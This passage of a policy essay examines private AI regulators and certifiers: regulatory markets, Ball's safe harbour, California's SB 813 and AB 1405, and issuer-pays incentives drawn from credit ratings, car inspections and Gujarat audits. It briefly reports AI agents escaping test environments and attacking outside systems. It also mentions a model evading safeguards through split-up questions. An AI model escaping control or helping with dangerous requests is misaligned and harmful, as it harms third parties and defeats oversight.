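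*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in how governments handle AI. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as fair hiring into requirements that an engineer can build to, so most governments hand the details to technical standards organisations, where industry has a lot of influence. Those details include decisions about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress, and voters can't remove the people who make those decisions.

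Their remedy is a regulatory market, which works in five steps:

1. Government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private companies apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Government obliges the firms in the industry to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets each firm choose which one.
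4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors its customers and penalises violations.
5. Government audits the regulators against the outcome, and can revoke the licence of one that falls short.

A hypothetical developer, Larch, operates in a state that has licensed three private regulators. The state bars the sale of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen. One regulator sends inspectors twice a year. Another charges less and uses software it built to continuously sample the requests people send to a model. Larch chooses this second regulator. A month later, the software finds that Larch's newest model will answer a dangerous question if the user splits it into small, innocent-looking ones. The regulator orders a repair and imposes a penalty. Larch may change regulators next year, but it must have one.

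This is closer to licensing than the word "market" suggests. If Larch may not operate without a regulator, and a regulator may forbid a release, then Larch needs a private company's permission. The advantage over a single agency is that three regulators can try three methods. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build tools like the sampling software themselves.

A state may find it hard to revoke a large regulator's licence. Suppose Larch's regulator oversees three of the five largest developers, and it missed dangerous answers that both of its rivals would have caught. If the state revokes its licence, all three developers need a replacement at once, and the other two regulators may not have the staff. The state must then either halt three companies or let them run unsupervised for a while. Officials who foresee that choice may give the regulator another chance. Each developer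 could keep a second regulator under contract, though it would have to pay for both.

Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators will work across borders. A regulator could hold licences from both California and France and adjust its service to each. A government with unusual requirements might have to pay more. They don't claim that the model suits every problem.

### Ball's opt-in version

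Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the competing private bodies but makes hiring one voluntary. A developer that opts in has to show one of these bodies that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return it gets a safe harbour, which protects it from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongs such as carelessness) that arise because a customer misused its model.

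The private body would examine the whole company, including models the company uses only internally. It might check whether the company screens training data for security weaknesses, monitors for illicit requests, and makes its models' safeguards hard to bypass. It could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

Suppose Larch opts in and gets its certificate. A criminal then uses Larch's model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue the criminal if he is found, but it can't recover its losses from Larch. Later, one of Larch's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escapes from an internal test and wrecks another company's servers. That company can sue Larch as if it had no certificate, because the damage didn't come from a customer's misuse.

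The safe harbour therefore still allows claims over loss of control, harm from internal use, and a model that malfunctions for a customer who did nothing wrong. Ball also leaves civil rights and consumer protection law unchanged.

These gaps became more important in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Ball's safe harbour does not cover an agent that attacks outsiders during its developer's own test. The case is harder if a customer gives an agent a vague and slightly reckless instruction and the agent then breaks into somebody's network. A court would have to decide whether this was misuse, as Larch would argue, or loss of control, as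 the victim would, so developers would still face some disputes about fault under the scheme.

Whether a developer opts in depends on what the protection is worth to it. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year in fees, extra testing and delay, and protects developers only from damages over misuse. Larch expects to pay $80 million a year in misuse damages and $40 million in other damages, so it saves $30 million by joining. A rival expects to pay $20 million over misuse and $300 million over agents that act on their own. Joining would cost the rival $50 million and save it $20 million, so the more dangerous company stays out unless the extra testing would also cut its other damages by more than $30 million.

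The reward also weakens Larch's incentive to prevent misuse, because the victims now bear the loss. The private body's standard has to make up for that weaker incentive. Ball, who considers tort law a poor tool for governing AI during its early, unstable years, accepts this tradeoff.

A developer that can choose its certifier may choose the most lenient one. Under the plan Ball described in his newsletter, government would audit the private certifiers, renew their licences periodically, and revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. A certifier could withdraw protection from a developer that stopped complying. The protection would also fail if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, so the hospital could still sue Larch if it had evidence of that. These safeguards are sensible and give Larch some reason to avoid a certifier that might lose its licence, but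 they all depend on someone in government noticing that a certifier has become lax.

They also do nothing about a company that stays out. If the certifier told Larch to hold back a model worth billions, Larch could give up its protection and release the model anyway. Ball wants "a modicum of order" and thinks absolute control is neither achievable nor on offer. He expects the practices of the leading companies to become a benchmark for the rest. That may well happen with ordinary security practices, but it is a poor answer to the problem of five developers, where most of the danger comes from the one that won't join.

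### What the laws require

According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. California doesn't yet have them. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits. On 9 September 2026, he signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require developers to use one.

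AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. It applies to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, an auditor may not check its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations and how the company should remedy any deficiencies. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

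SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). The bill requires the agency to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Grounds for removal include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's competence. The developer may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This partly reduces the conflict of interest that arises when certifiers are paid by their customers.

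Under these laws, Larch could release a model in California in 2027 without hiring an IVO, but it would still have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law. If Larch did hire one and the IVO found a serious fault, SB 813 would give the IVO no power to make Larch fix it.

Newsom's order of 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), speeds up both laws. Its recitals mention apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that defeated companies' security protocols. It requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

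The Mondaq article gives two dates for the registry's new deadline, 1 May 2027 in its main text and 1 December 2027 in its closing list. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December for the main work on the registry, so the December date is more likely.

| Measure | Who must undergo an audit | Who picks the auditor | Legal effect of passing | Dates |
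|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, early version | Nobody | The developer | A court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim shows otherwise | Legislators replaced it before passage |
| SB 813, as signed | Nobody | The developer | The fact that an audit took place is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it | Signed 9 September 2026; in force 1 January 2027; IVO criteria due 1 May 2027 |
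| AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | The company that wants an audit | None of its own | Signed 9 September 2026; registry probably due 1 December 2027; unregistered audits unlawful from 1 January 2029 |
| Newsom's order | Nobody | It asks experts whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers | None | Signed 18 September 2026; recommendations due 16 November 2026 |
| California's November recommendations | Developers of frontier models | The developer, unless the state decides to assign auditors | No protection from lawsuits proposed; findings go to the state | Published November 2026; no force unless legislators act |

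Connecticut has a pilot for up to five IVOs, and Virginia has a study. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory, which guarantees auditors some customers, whereas California's auditors have to persuade companies to hire them.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the newly elected members take their seats in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (1 December 2026) that the new majority's AI policy was still unclear and that the states might move faster.

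### How the liability protection shrank

SB 813 began much closer to Ball's plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official digest of an early version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements.

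If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer had been careful until the victim produced enough evidence that it had not. People who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption's main effect would have been to give the certificate extra weight. This protection was weaker than Ball's because a victim could overcome it, but it covered more kinds of claim because it did not depend on a customer having misused the model.

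Later versions dropped the presumption, and the digests don't explain why. The signed law says that an audit following a standard identified under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. The Mondaq article says the exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

That reading may be too kind to companies. The clause applies to the fact that somebody performed an audit, whether or not the company passed. Suppose Larch hires an auditor whose report warns that the model will help people attack hospital computers, and Larch releases it anyway. When a hospital sues, the hospital's lawyers will want the jury to see that report, so an audit that Larch ignored could leave it worse off than no audit.

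This is fairer to victims than the presumption, and it gives a developer a good reason to act on an auditor's findings, but less reason to hire an auditor. Demand for audits may have to come from others, such as investors, whom the Mondaq article advises to ask about audits before they buy into an AI company.

The legislature also narrowed the bill's definition of a covered audit. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The signed definition mentions only controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. IVOs must be expert in AI risks more generally, but the audits that the two laws regulate are mostly about compliance.

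### California's November recommendations

The recommendations that Newsom's order called for appeared in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it two days later. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on it, and parts of it resemble her regulatory market.

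The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests, run them continuously, and send the state their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or skill.

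Larch could then no longer go without an auditor. It might also be unable to choose its own, because the report asks the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assignment would keep developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the same problem by proposing a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. But assignment would also remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods, unless the state gave more work to auditors that found more faults.

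The report also proposes letting state officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Neither Hadfield and Clark nor Ball would give this power to a private body. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

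This is a power to block, not a licence, but it would provide a way to stop a developer that ignores its auditor, which California's present laws do not. The legislature would have to enact it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown powers and incident reporting.

### Can government judge regulators if it can't regulate?

Private regulators appeal to people who think government lacks the skill to oversee AI developers. But in each of these schemes, government has to decide which private regulators are good enough, and it's not obvious that this takes less skill.

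Hadfield and Clark's answer depends on separating the goal from the method. A legislature decides how much risk to accept, which is a political question it can answer without understanding how a model works. The private regulator does the technical work of measuring the risk. This division is reasonable for many harms. Suppose one regulator's banks let through one fraudulent transaction in 1,000 and another's let through two. After 100,000 transactions each, the counts would be about 100 and 200, and an official with no technical training could tell which regulator was doing better.

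Government can judge a private regulator by its results when harms are frequent enough to count, as with fraud, illegal posts, biased hiring and car accidents, which are among Hadfield and Clark's examples. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so government has to judge the regulator's tests, which takes technical knowledge that government wasn't supposed to need. Ball thinks the goals are still vague. That is a reason to let the private bodies set the standards, but it also leaves government with little to measure those bodies against.

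Fathom, a nonprofit at which Ball was a fellow when he wrote his framework, has promoted the IVO model in state legislatures. It defends much the same division of labour, in which elected officials decide which outcomes are acceptable and independent experts develop and update the tests for them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. The January 2026 version covered by this analysis would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety to supply technical expertise and designate the IVOs. An applicant for designation would have submitted a plan for reducing risks, carried it out, and reported every year on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate.

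Part of Fathom's answer was that government should acquire enough skill of its own to judge a plan it could not have written. That seems right, but the signed law left out the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which mainly looks after the state's own administration. The agency's minimum criteria for an IVO cover expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence. None concerns whether the systems an IVO has examined turn out to be safe, though the agency may add criteria.

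The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a practical way to draw on the companies' knowledge, since they have most of it. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 in similar terms, with developers, which hold much of the expertise, designing their own safety practices and public bodies verifying their claims. But an agency that learns the subject from the companies may also come to see their current practices as the best available.

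England and Wales have some experience of regulating regulators. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, the Legal Services Board, a public body, oversees several regulators of lawyers, and some law firms can choose between them. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. The Board commissioned a review, which found that the firm's regulator had not acted adequately. Officials understand legal services well, but the Board still recognised the regulator's failure only after the money had gone, and an AI regulator's failure might not leave time for a review.

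Government could look for failures earlier by giving each private regulator 30 AI models with planted flaws and counting how many it finds. American medical laboratories already have to take a similar test, in which they analyse samples whose contents the testers know. If the pass mark were 25, a regulator that detects 90% of such flaws would pass about 93% of the time, while one that detects 60% would pass less than 1% of the time. Planting the flaws takes expertise, but one small team could write the tests for every regulator in the country, so government would need far fewer specialists than if it inspected every developer itself. The tests would cover only the kinds of flaw the team had thought of, so a regulator could score full marks and still miss other dangers.

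## Do certifiers go easy on the firms that pay them?

If Larch, the hypothetical developer, chooses and pays its certifier, the certifier has a reason to keep Larch happy. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the companies that issue bonds and pay agencies to rate them. Most audits of company accounts work the same way. The certifier also has a reason to be strict, because it may lose its licence and its other customers if people learn that its certificates mean little.

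Which reason is stronger depends on three quantities. Let F be the extra fees a certifier attracts by being lenient, p the chance that somebody exposes it, and L what exposure would cost it. A certifier that cares only about money will be lenient when

F > p × L

Suppose leniency would earn a certifier an extra $20 million a year, and exposure would destroy its whole business, worth $500 million. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the expected loss is $50 million a year, so the certifier makes more money by staying honest. Leniency is more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 4%.

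A 10% chance is plausible for everyday faults that customers notice. But suppose the certifier overlooks a flaw that will come to light only if it causes a catastrophe, and the chance of that is one in a thousand each year. The expected loss is then $500,000 a year, a fortieth of the extra fees. After ten years the certifier would have collected an extra $200 million, with a 99% chance that nobody had found out. Heavier penalties wouldn't help much, because L would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the certifier, and a firm worth $500 million could pay only a small fraction of that. The remaining option is to raise p, which requires someone to detect leniency before it leads to a disaster.

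A principled certifier might stay strict anyway, but it can lose business to laxer competitors. If one certifier starts to overlook awkward results, developers will move to it until the strict ones relax or close. This is the race to the bottom that critics of issuer-pays fear. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, model two firms that inspect cars. The firms do better if both report honestly than if both pass cars that should fail, because they share the same drivers either way and a firm that cheats risks its concession, but each is still tempted to cheat.

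### Shopping among honest certifiers

Published certificates can be too generous even if every certifier is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show this with a model of a company selling an asset. The company can ask one or two rating agencies for a private "shadow rating" and pays extra to publish a rating. Each agency gives its honest estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the company publishes only the higher of two ratings, the published rating is too high on average.

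The size of the bias depends on how much honest raters disagree. Suppose certifiers score a model's safety out of 100, and their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation (the typical size of an error) is 2 points, the higher of two scores will be about 1 point too high on average. If it is 15 points, the higher of two will be about 8 points too high, and the highest of five about 17.

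In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, sellers of simple assets publish every rating they get, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. When assets are complex enough for ratings to differ widely, sellers profit by hiding the lower rating. A seller who plans to shop for ratings may even prefer an asset that is harder to rate. Investors overpay only if they don't realise that sellers are hiding ratings.

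Skreta and Veldkamp built the model to explain the inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and they wanted to know why an upward bias had appeared only recently. They point to the growth of complicated securities. Sales of one type, collateralized debt obligations built from other financial products, rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. They admit that the raters may have just been unlucky.

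AI evaluations look more like the complicated securities than like ordinary bonds. Two competent teams can get very different results from the same model because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent longer trying to make it misbehave. Larch could commission three private evaluations and publish the most favorable one. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, which relies on a variety of methods, because in Skreta and Veldkamp's model more raters give the seller more ratings to choose from.

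Making investors pay for ratings would remove this bias, but each investor would rather read a copy that somebody else paid for, so the market for ratings might collapse. The same would probably happen if an AI developer's customers had to commission the safety tests.

### What happened when competition increased

Credit rating offers a test of this because Fitch became a serious third competitor in a business that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare how the two older agencies behaved where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

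The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. Those ratings were less closely related to bonds' market values and predicted default less well. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

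Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had simply grown fastest where defaults were hard to foresee, and found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. They prefer an explanation based on reputation, though they can't rule out ratings shopping. An agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and a new rival reduces those profits, so competition lowers L in the condition above. They think concern for reputation could help keep ratings accurate, even though defaults are infrequent and may come years after the rating, which makes feedback slow and imprecise. AI catastrophes would be far rarer than defaults, so reputation would probably do less to keep an AI certifier strict about them.

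Car inspections provide more direct evidence, because the owner wants the car to pass while other people breathe its exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

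Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. Nearby competitors had no such effect on garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.

The New York effect is small, but most of those garages already had plenty of competition. Barahona and colleagues studied what happens when competition first arrives in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half of the markets in their study had only one firm, and the government brought additional firms into 13 markets. They compared the same cars and firms before and after a competitor entered, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

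After a competitor entered the market, cars were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the whole inspection at the existing firm. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the firm rejected half as many polluting cars as before. The effect was strongest where a firm lost a monopoly, and further competitors added little, which would explain the New York result. Pollution monitors in the affected markets recorded about 20% more pollution.

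Lenient inspection was still better than none. Barahona and colleagues estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with a single inspection firm, and that abolishing inspections would raise that gap to 56%. Competition therefore eliminated a little over half of the benefit that a single firm would provide. Their April draft concluded that only a single operator in each market could solve the problem. The later *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* makes the weaker claim that a single operator is effective, which is easier to defend.

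### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Even so, the audited firms told researchers they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

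Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants and left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
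- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut these false reports by 80%. The plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

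Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Keeping out a few dishonest auditors with a better licensing exam would therefore not have solved the problem. The result also suggests that California shouldn't expect too much from the independence rules in AB 1405, since similar safeguards had failed in Gujarat.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. Random assignment alone would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, and if the fee were raised without checks, plants could still pay auditors on the side.

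The setting was also unusually favourable, because two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, while two honest teams testing an AI model for deception might not.

### Breast implants and electrical goods

Certification can also fail when there is no proof that the certifier meant to be lenient. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law let PIP choose and pay a private certifier, and TÜV Rheinland of Germany approved its quality system from 1997. TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they came. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants.

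TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too. In 2017, the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV could have missed the fraud without going easy on PIP for the fees, because a certifier that does only what the contract and the law require can fail to catch a customer who is determined to cheat. European rules now require unannounced audits of medical device makers.

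The best evidence for issuer-pays is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American company whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, but retailers, electricians and the public widely trust it. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, attributes this trust to buyers' interest in their own safety. Someone who buys a toaster is usually the person it might electrocute, so buyers want safe toasters and manufacturers want a mark that buyers believe. Lenient testing would make the mark worthless to the manufacturers. UL also earned its authority while it answered to the fire insurers who founded it.

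Weil's explanation is persuasive, but the other cases suggest that it's incomplete. Women with PIP implants had a strong interest in safe ones, but this didn't protect them because neither they nor their surgeons could tell what was inside. Drivers in Chile have a personal interest in working brakes and almost none in clean exhaust, so on Weil's account competition should have corrupted the safety test less than the emissions test. But pass rates for both rose by about 5 points. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, possibly because drivers learned about the faults anyway and made repairs or drove more carefully.

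It seems the people at risk must also be able to find out when a certificate is wrong. Electrical goods meet that condition fairly well, because a faulty appliance tends to fail within a few years, in a house where an investigator can examine it. UL also makes unannounced visits to factories to check that manufacturers are still making the product it tested.

Some AI risks resemble those of electrical goods. A bank that buys an AI agent will suffer if the agent leaks its data or makes bad payments, and it will probably notice. Developers that want the bank's business have a reason to pay for a serious test, so issuer-pays may work tolerably well. But most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer. As Weil points out, a rogue model might also attack another company without harming its developer or its user. Customers put little pressure on certifiers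 to be strict about these harms, and some would prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

### Paying private regulators for vigilance

Government could reward strictness if customers won't. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market to work out what the government should pay for.

The model has a government, private regulators and AI companies racing to bring out new capabilities. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe work. The companies see its decision, then choose whether to develop safely always, never, or only when the regulator has invested. An unsafe company moves faster and so tends to win the race, but it risks causing a disaster, and a regulator that catches it will slow it down. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most.

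Good methods leave a regulator worse off by 1 unit, and the government's payment is 1.2 units for each company it oversees. In the standard case, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does. The government can offer a bounty, which it pays when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses unsafe conduct, a scheme that Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives. If companies take care only when the regulator is good, regulators earn the following:

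| Scheme | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1: companies behave, so there is nobody to catch | 0: companies misbehave, but it catches none of them |
| Vigilant incentives | 0.2: companies behave, so it keeps the 1.2 and pays the cost of 1 | 0: companies misbehave unseen, so it loses the payment |

Paying regulators a bounty for the misconduct they catch is less efficient than it sounds. Government pays only for results, but a good regulator deters the misconduct it would be paid to catch. Over time, regulators stop investing and companies stop being careful. Under vigilant incentives, regulators profit from deterring misconduct, so many of them invest.

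More generally, suppose a poor regulator has a chance q of catching an unsafe company. The payment g then has to satisfy

g > 1 / (1 − q²)

The share of unsafe companies that a poor regulator catches, q, is squared because companies compete in pairs and the regulator has to catch both. If a poor regulator catches none, any payment above 1 is enough. If it catches half, the payment has to exceed 1.33, because it keeps the payment more often.

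Vigilant incentives don't always produce good regulators. If companies would cut corners whatever the regulator did, a good regulator would often lose its payment too, and many would stop trying. Bova and colleagues partly welcome this, because it keeps regulators from slowing companies down where the risk is low. In their model, a single government regulator that detects violations equally well prevents more unsafe work, but it also holds back more work that society would want.

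The scheme depends heavily on government finding what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assume in their model that it always does, and they stress that government would need its own ability to monitor AI companies. If government discovers only a fraction d of the misses, a regulator with poor methods keeps its payment whenever a miss goes undiscovered. Good methods then pay only if g × d is greater than 1. With a payment of 1.2 times the cost of good methods, government would have to find more than 83% of the misses. If it found 10%, the payment would have to be more than ten times that cost. This is the problem of exposure again. If government learns of misses only through catastrophes, no affordable payment solves it.

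### How developers choose and pay evaluators now

Frontier developers already use outside evaluators, mostly voluntarily. They decide whom to invite, how long the tests last and how much of the model the evaluators can see. Money is a smaller part of the relationship than the issuer-pays model would suggest. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has a policy of not charging developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

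Such evaluators can still lose early access to the next model if the developer gives it to a gentler evaluator. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR was right to disclose this, and it doesn't show that OpenAI changed any finding, but an auditor whose client can veto the report isn't independent in the ordinary sense.

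OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch later said it should have been more open.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much to rely on an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, as PIP did. Stating an audit's level would discourage a developer from presenting a week of restricted testing as a full audit, though it wouldn't change who hires the auditor.

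The resident evaluators Amodei wants would see much more than visitors do, but they would also spend their days among the people they are judging. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since auditors there became more truthful when the incentives changed, but those auditors visited a plant for about three days a year.

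### Remedies for a market with a handful of developers

Some of the remedies work less well in a small market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas frontier AI may have five developers and three qualified certifiers.

Random assignment would still stop Larch from shopping for a lenient certifier. But each new draw would give another team of outsiders access to Larch's secrets, and the team might need months to learn how Larch's systems work. Drawing a new certifier every two or three years would be a reasonable compromise. Developers could still offer evaluators other favours, such as a well-paid job after the audit, and in a field this small most evaluators could expect such an offer. Banning evaluators from taking these jobs for a couple of years would help, but would make them harder to recruit.

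Pooling fees is easier with few developers. If a proper audit cost $20 million per company each year, a levy on five companies would have to raise only $100 million a year, a small sum for an industry that raises tens of billions for computing power. The levy would have to be compulsory. In a voluntary pool, a developer that paid a fifth of the budget could threaten to leave, which would again give certifiers a reason to go easy on it.

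Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure the most. Suppose a second team repeats 20% of audits and detects leniency half the time. The certifier in the opening example then faces a 10% chance of exposure and an expected loss of $50 million, against a gain of only $20 million, so honesty is again more profitable even if no disaster exposes the leniency. With five audits a year, though, 20% is a single audit, and one disagreement might be due to chance. Repeating a random fifth of the tests within every audit would be better. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same access, and a rule about how much effort each team makes. Without that rule, a more persistent second team would make every certifier look lenient.

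Making certifiers liable for the harm their customers cause would raise L, but only up to what a certifier can pay, which is trivial compared with the damage from a catastrophe. Weil proposes that the insurers in his scheme disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Applying that rule to certifiers would be more useful than making them liable for a share of the eventual damages, because a court could act on a false report as soon as a repeat check revealed it.

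Publishing evaluations is the most direct remedy for shopping. Larch couldn't hide two bad evaluations if the law required it to register each one before testing began, as drug companies now register clinical trials. Skreta and Veldkamp note that bond issuers often adjust a security while they negotiate its rating, so the agency never rated the exact product that goes on sale. Larch could likewise retrain its model slightly after a bad result and claim that the old score no longer applied. The register would therefore have to cover every version tested and record what changed between them. Some findings, such as how to get a recipe for a pathogen out of a model, should go only to the state.

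All of these remedies need a public authority that can compel developers to take part. The authority would need to know how to test a model only for the repeat checks, and it could hire a second team to do those.

Evidence from Chile supports a more drastic remedy, in which several certifiers bid for a contract and the winner inspects everyone for a fixed term. Developers could not shop around for a lenient certifier, and the threat of losing the next contract would give the winner a reason to work well, if the state could judge the quality of its work. But car inspection is a settled technology, so Chile loses little by having only one inspector. AI testing is still changing quickly, and a single certifier's blind spot would affect every developer. Barahona and colleagues also consider keeping several inspectors, assigning each driver to one of them and taxing switches. That would suit AI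 better, because certifiers could keep trying different methods without competing to please the companies they judge.

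## What do self-regulating bodies in nuclear power, electricity and finance show?

An industry can keep its members from shopping for a lenient inspector by creating a single inspectorate that all of them must use. Such a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is run or funded by the industry, sets rules for its members and checks that they follow them. Because the members judge one another, they may all choose to be lenient. American nuclear operators, power companies and stockbrokers have had SROs for decades, with quite different results.

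### Nuclear operators inspect one another

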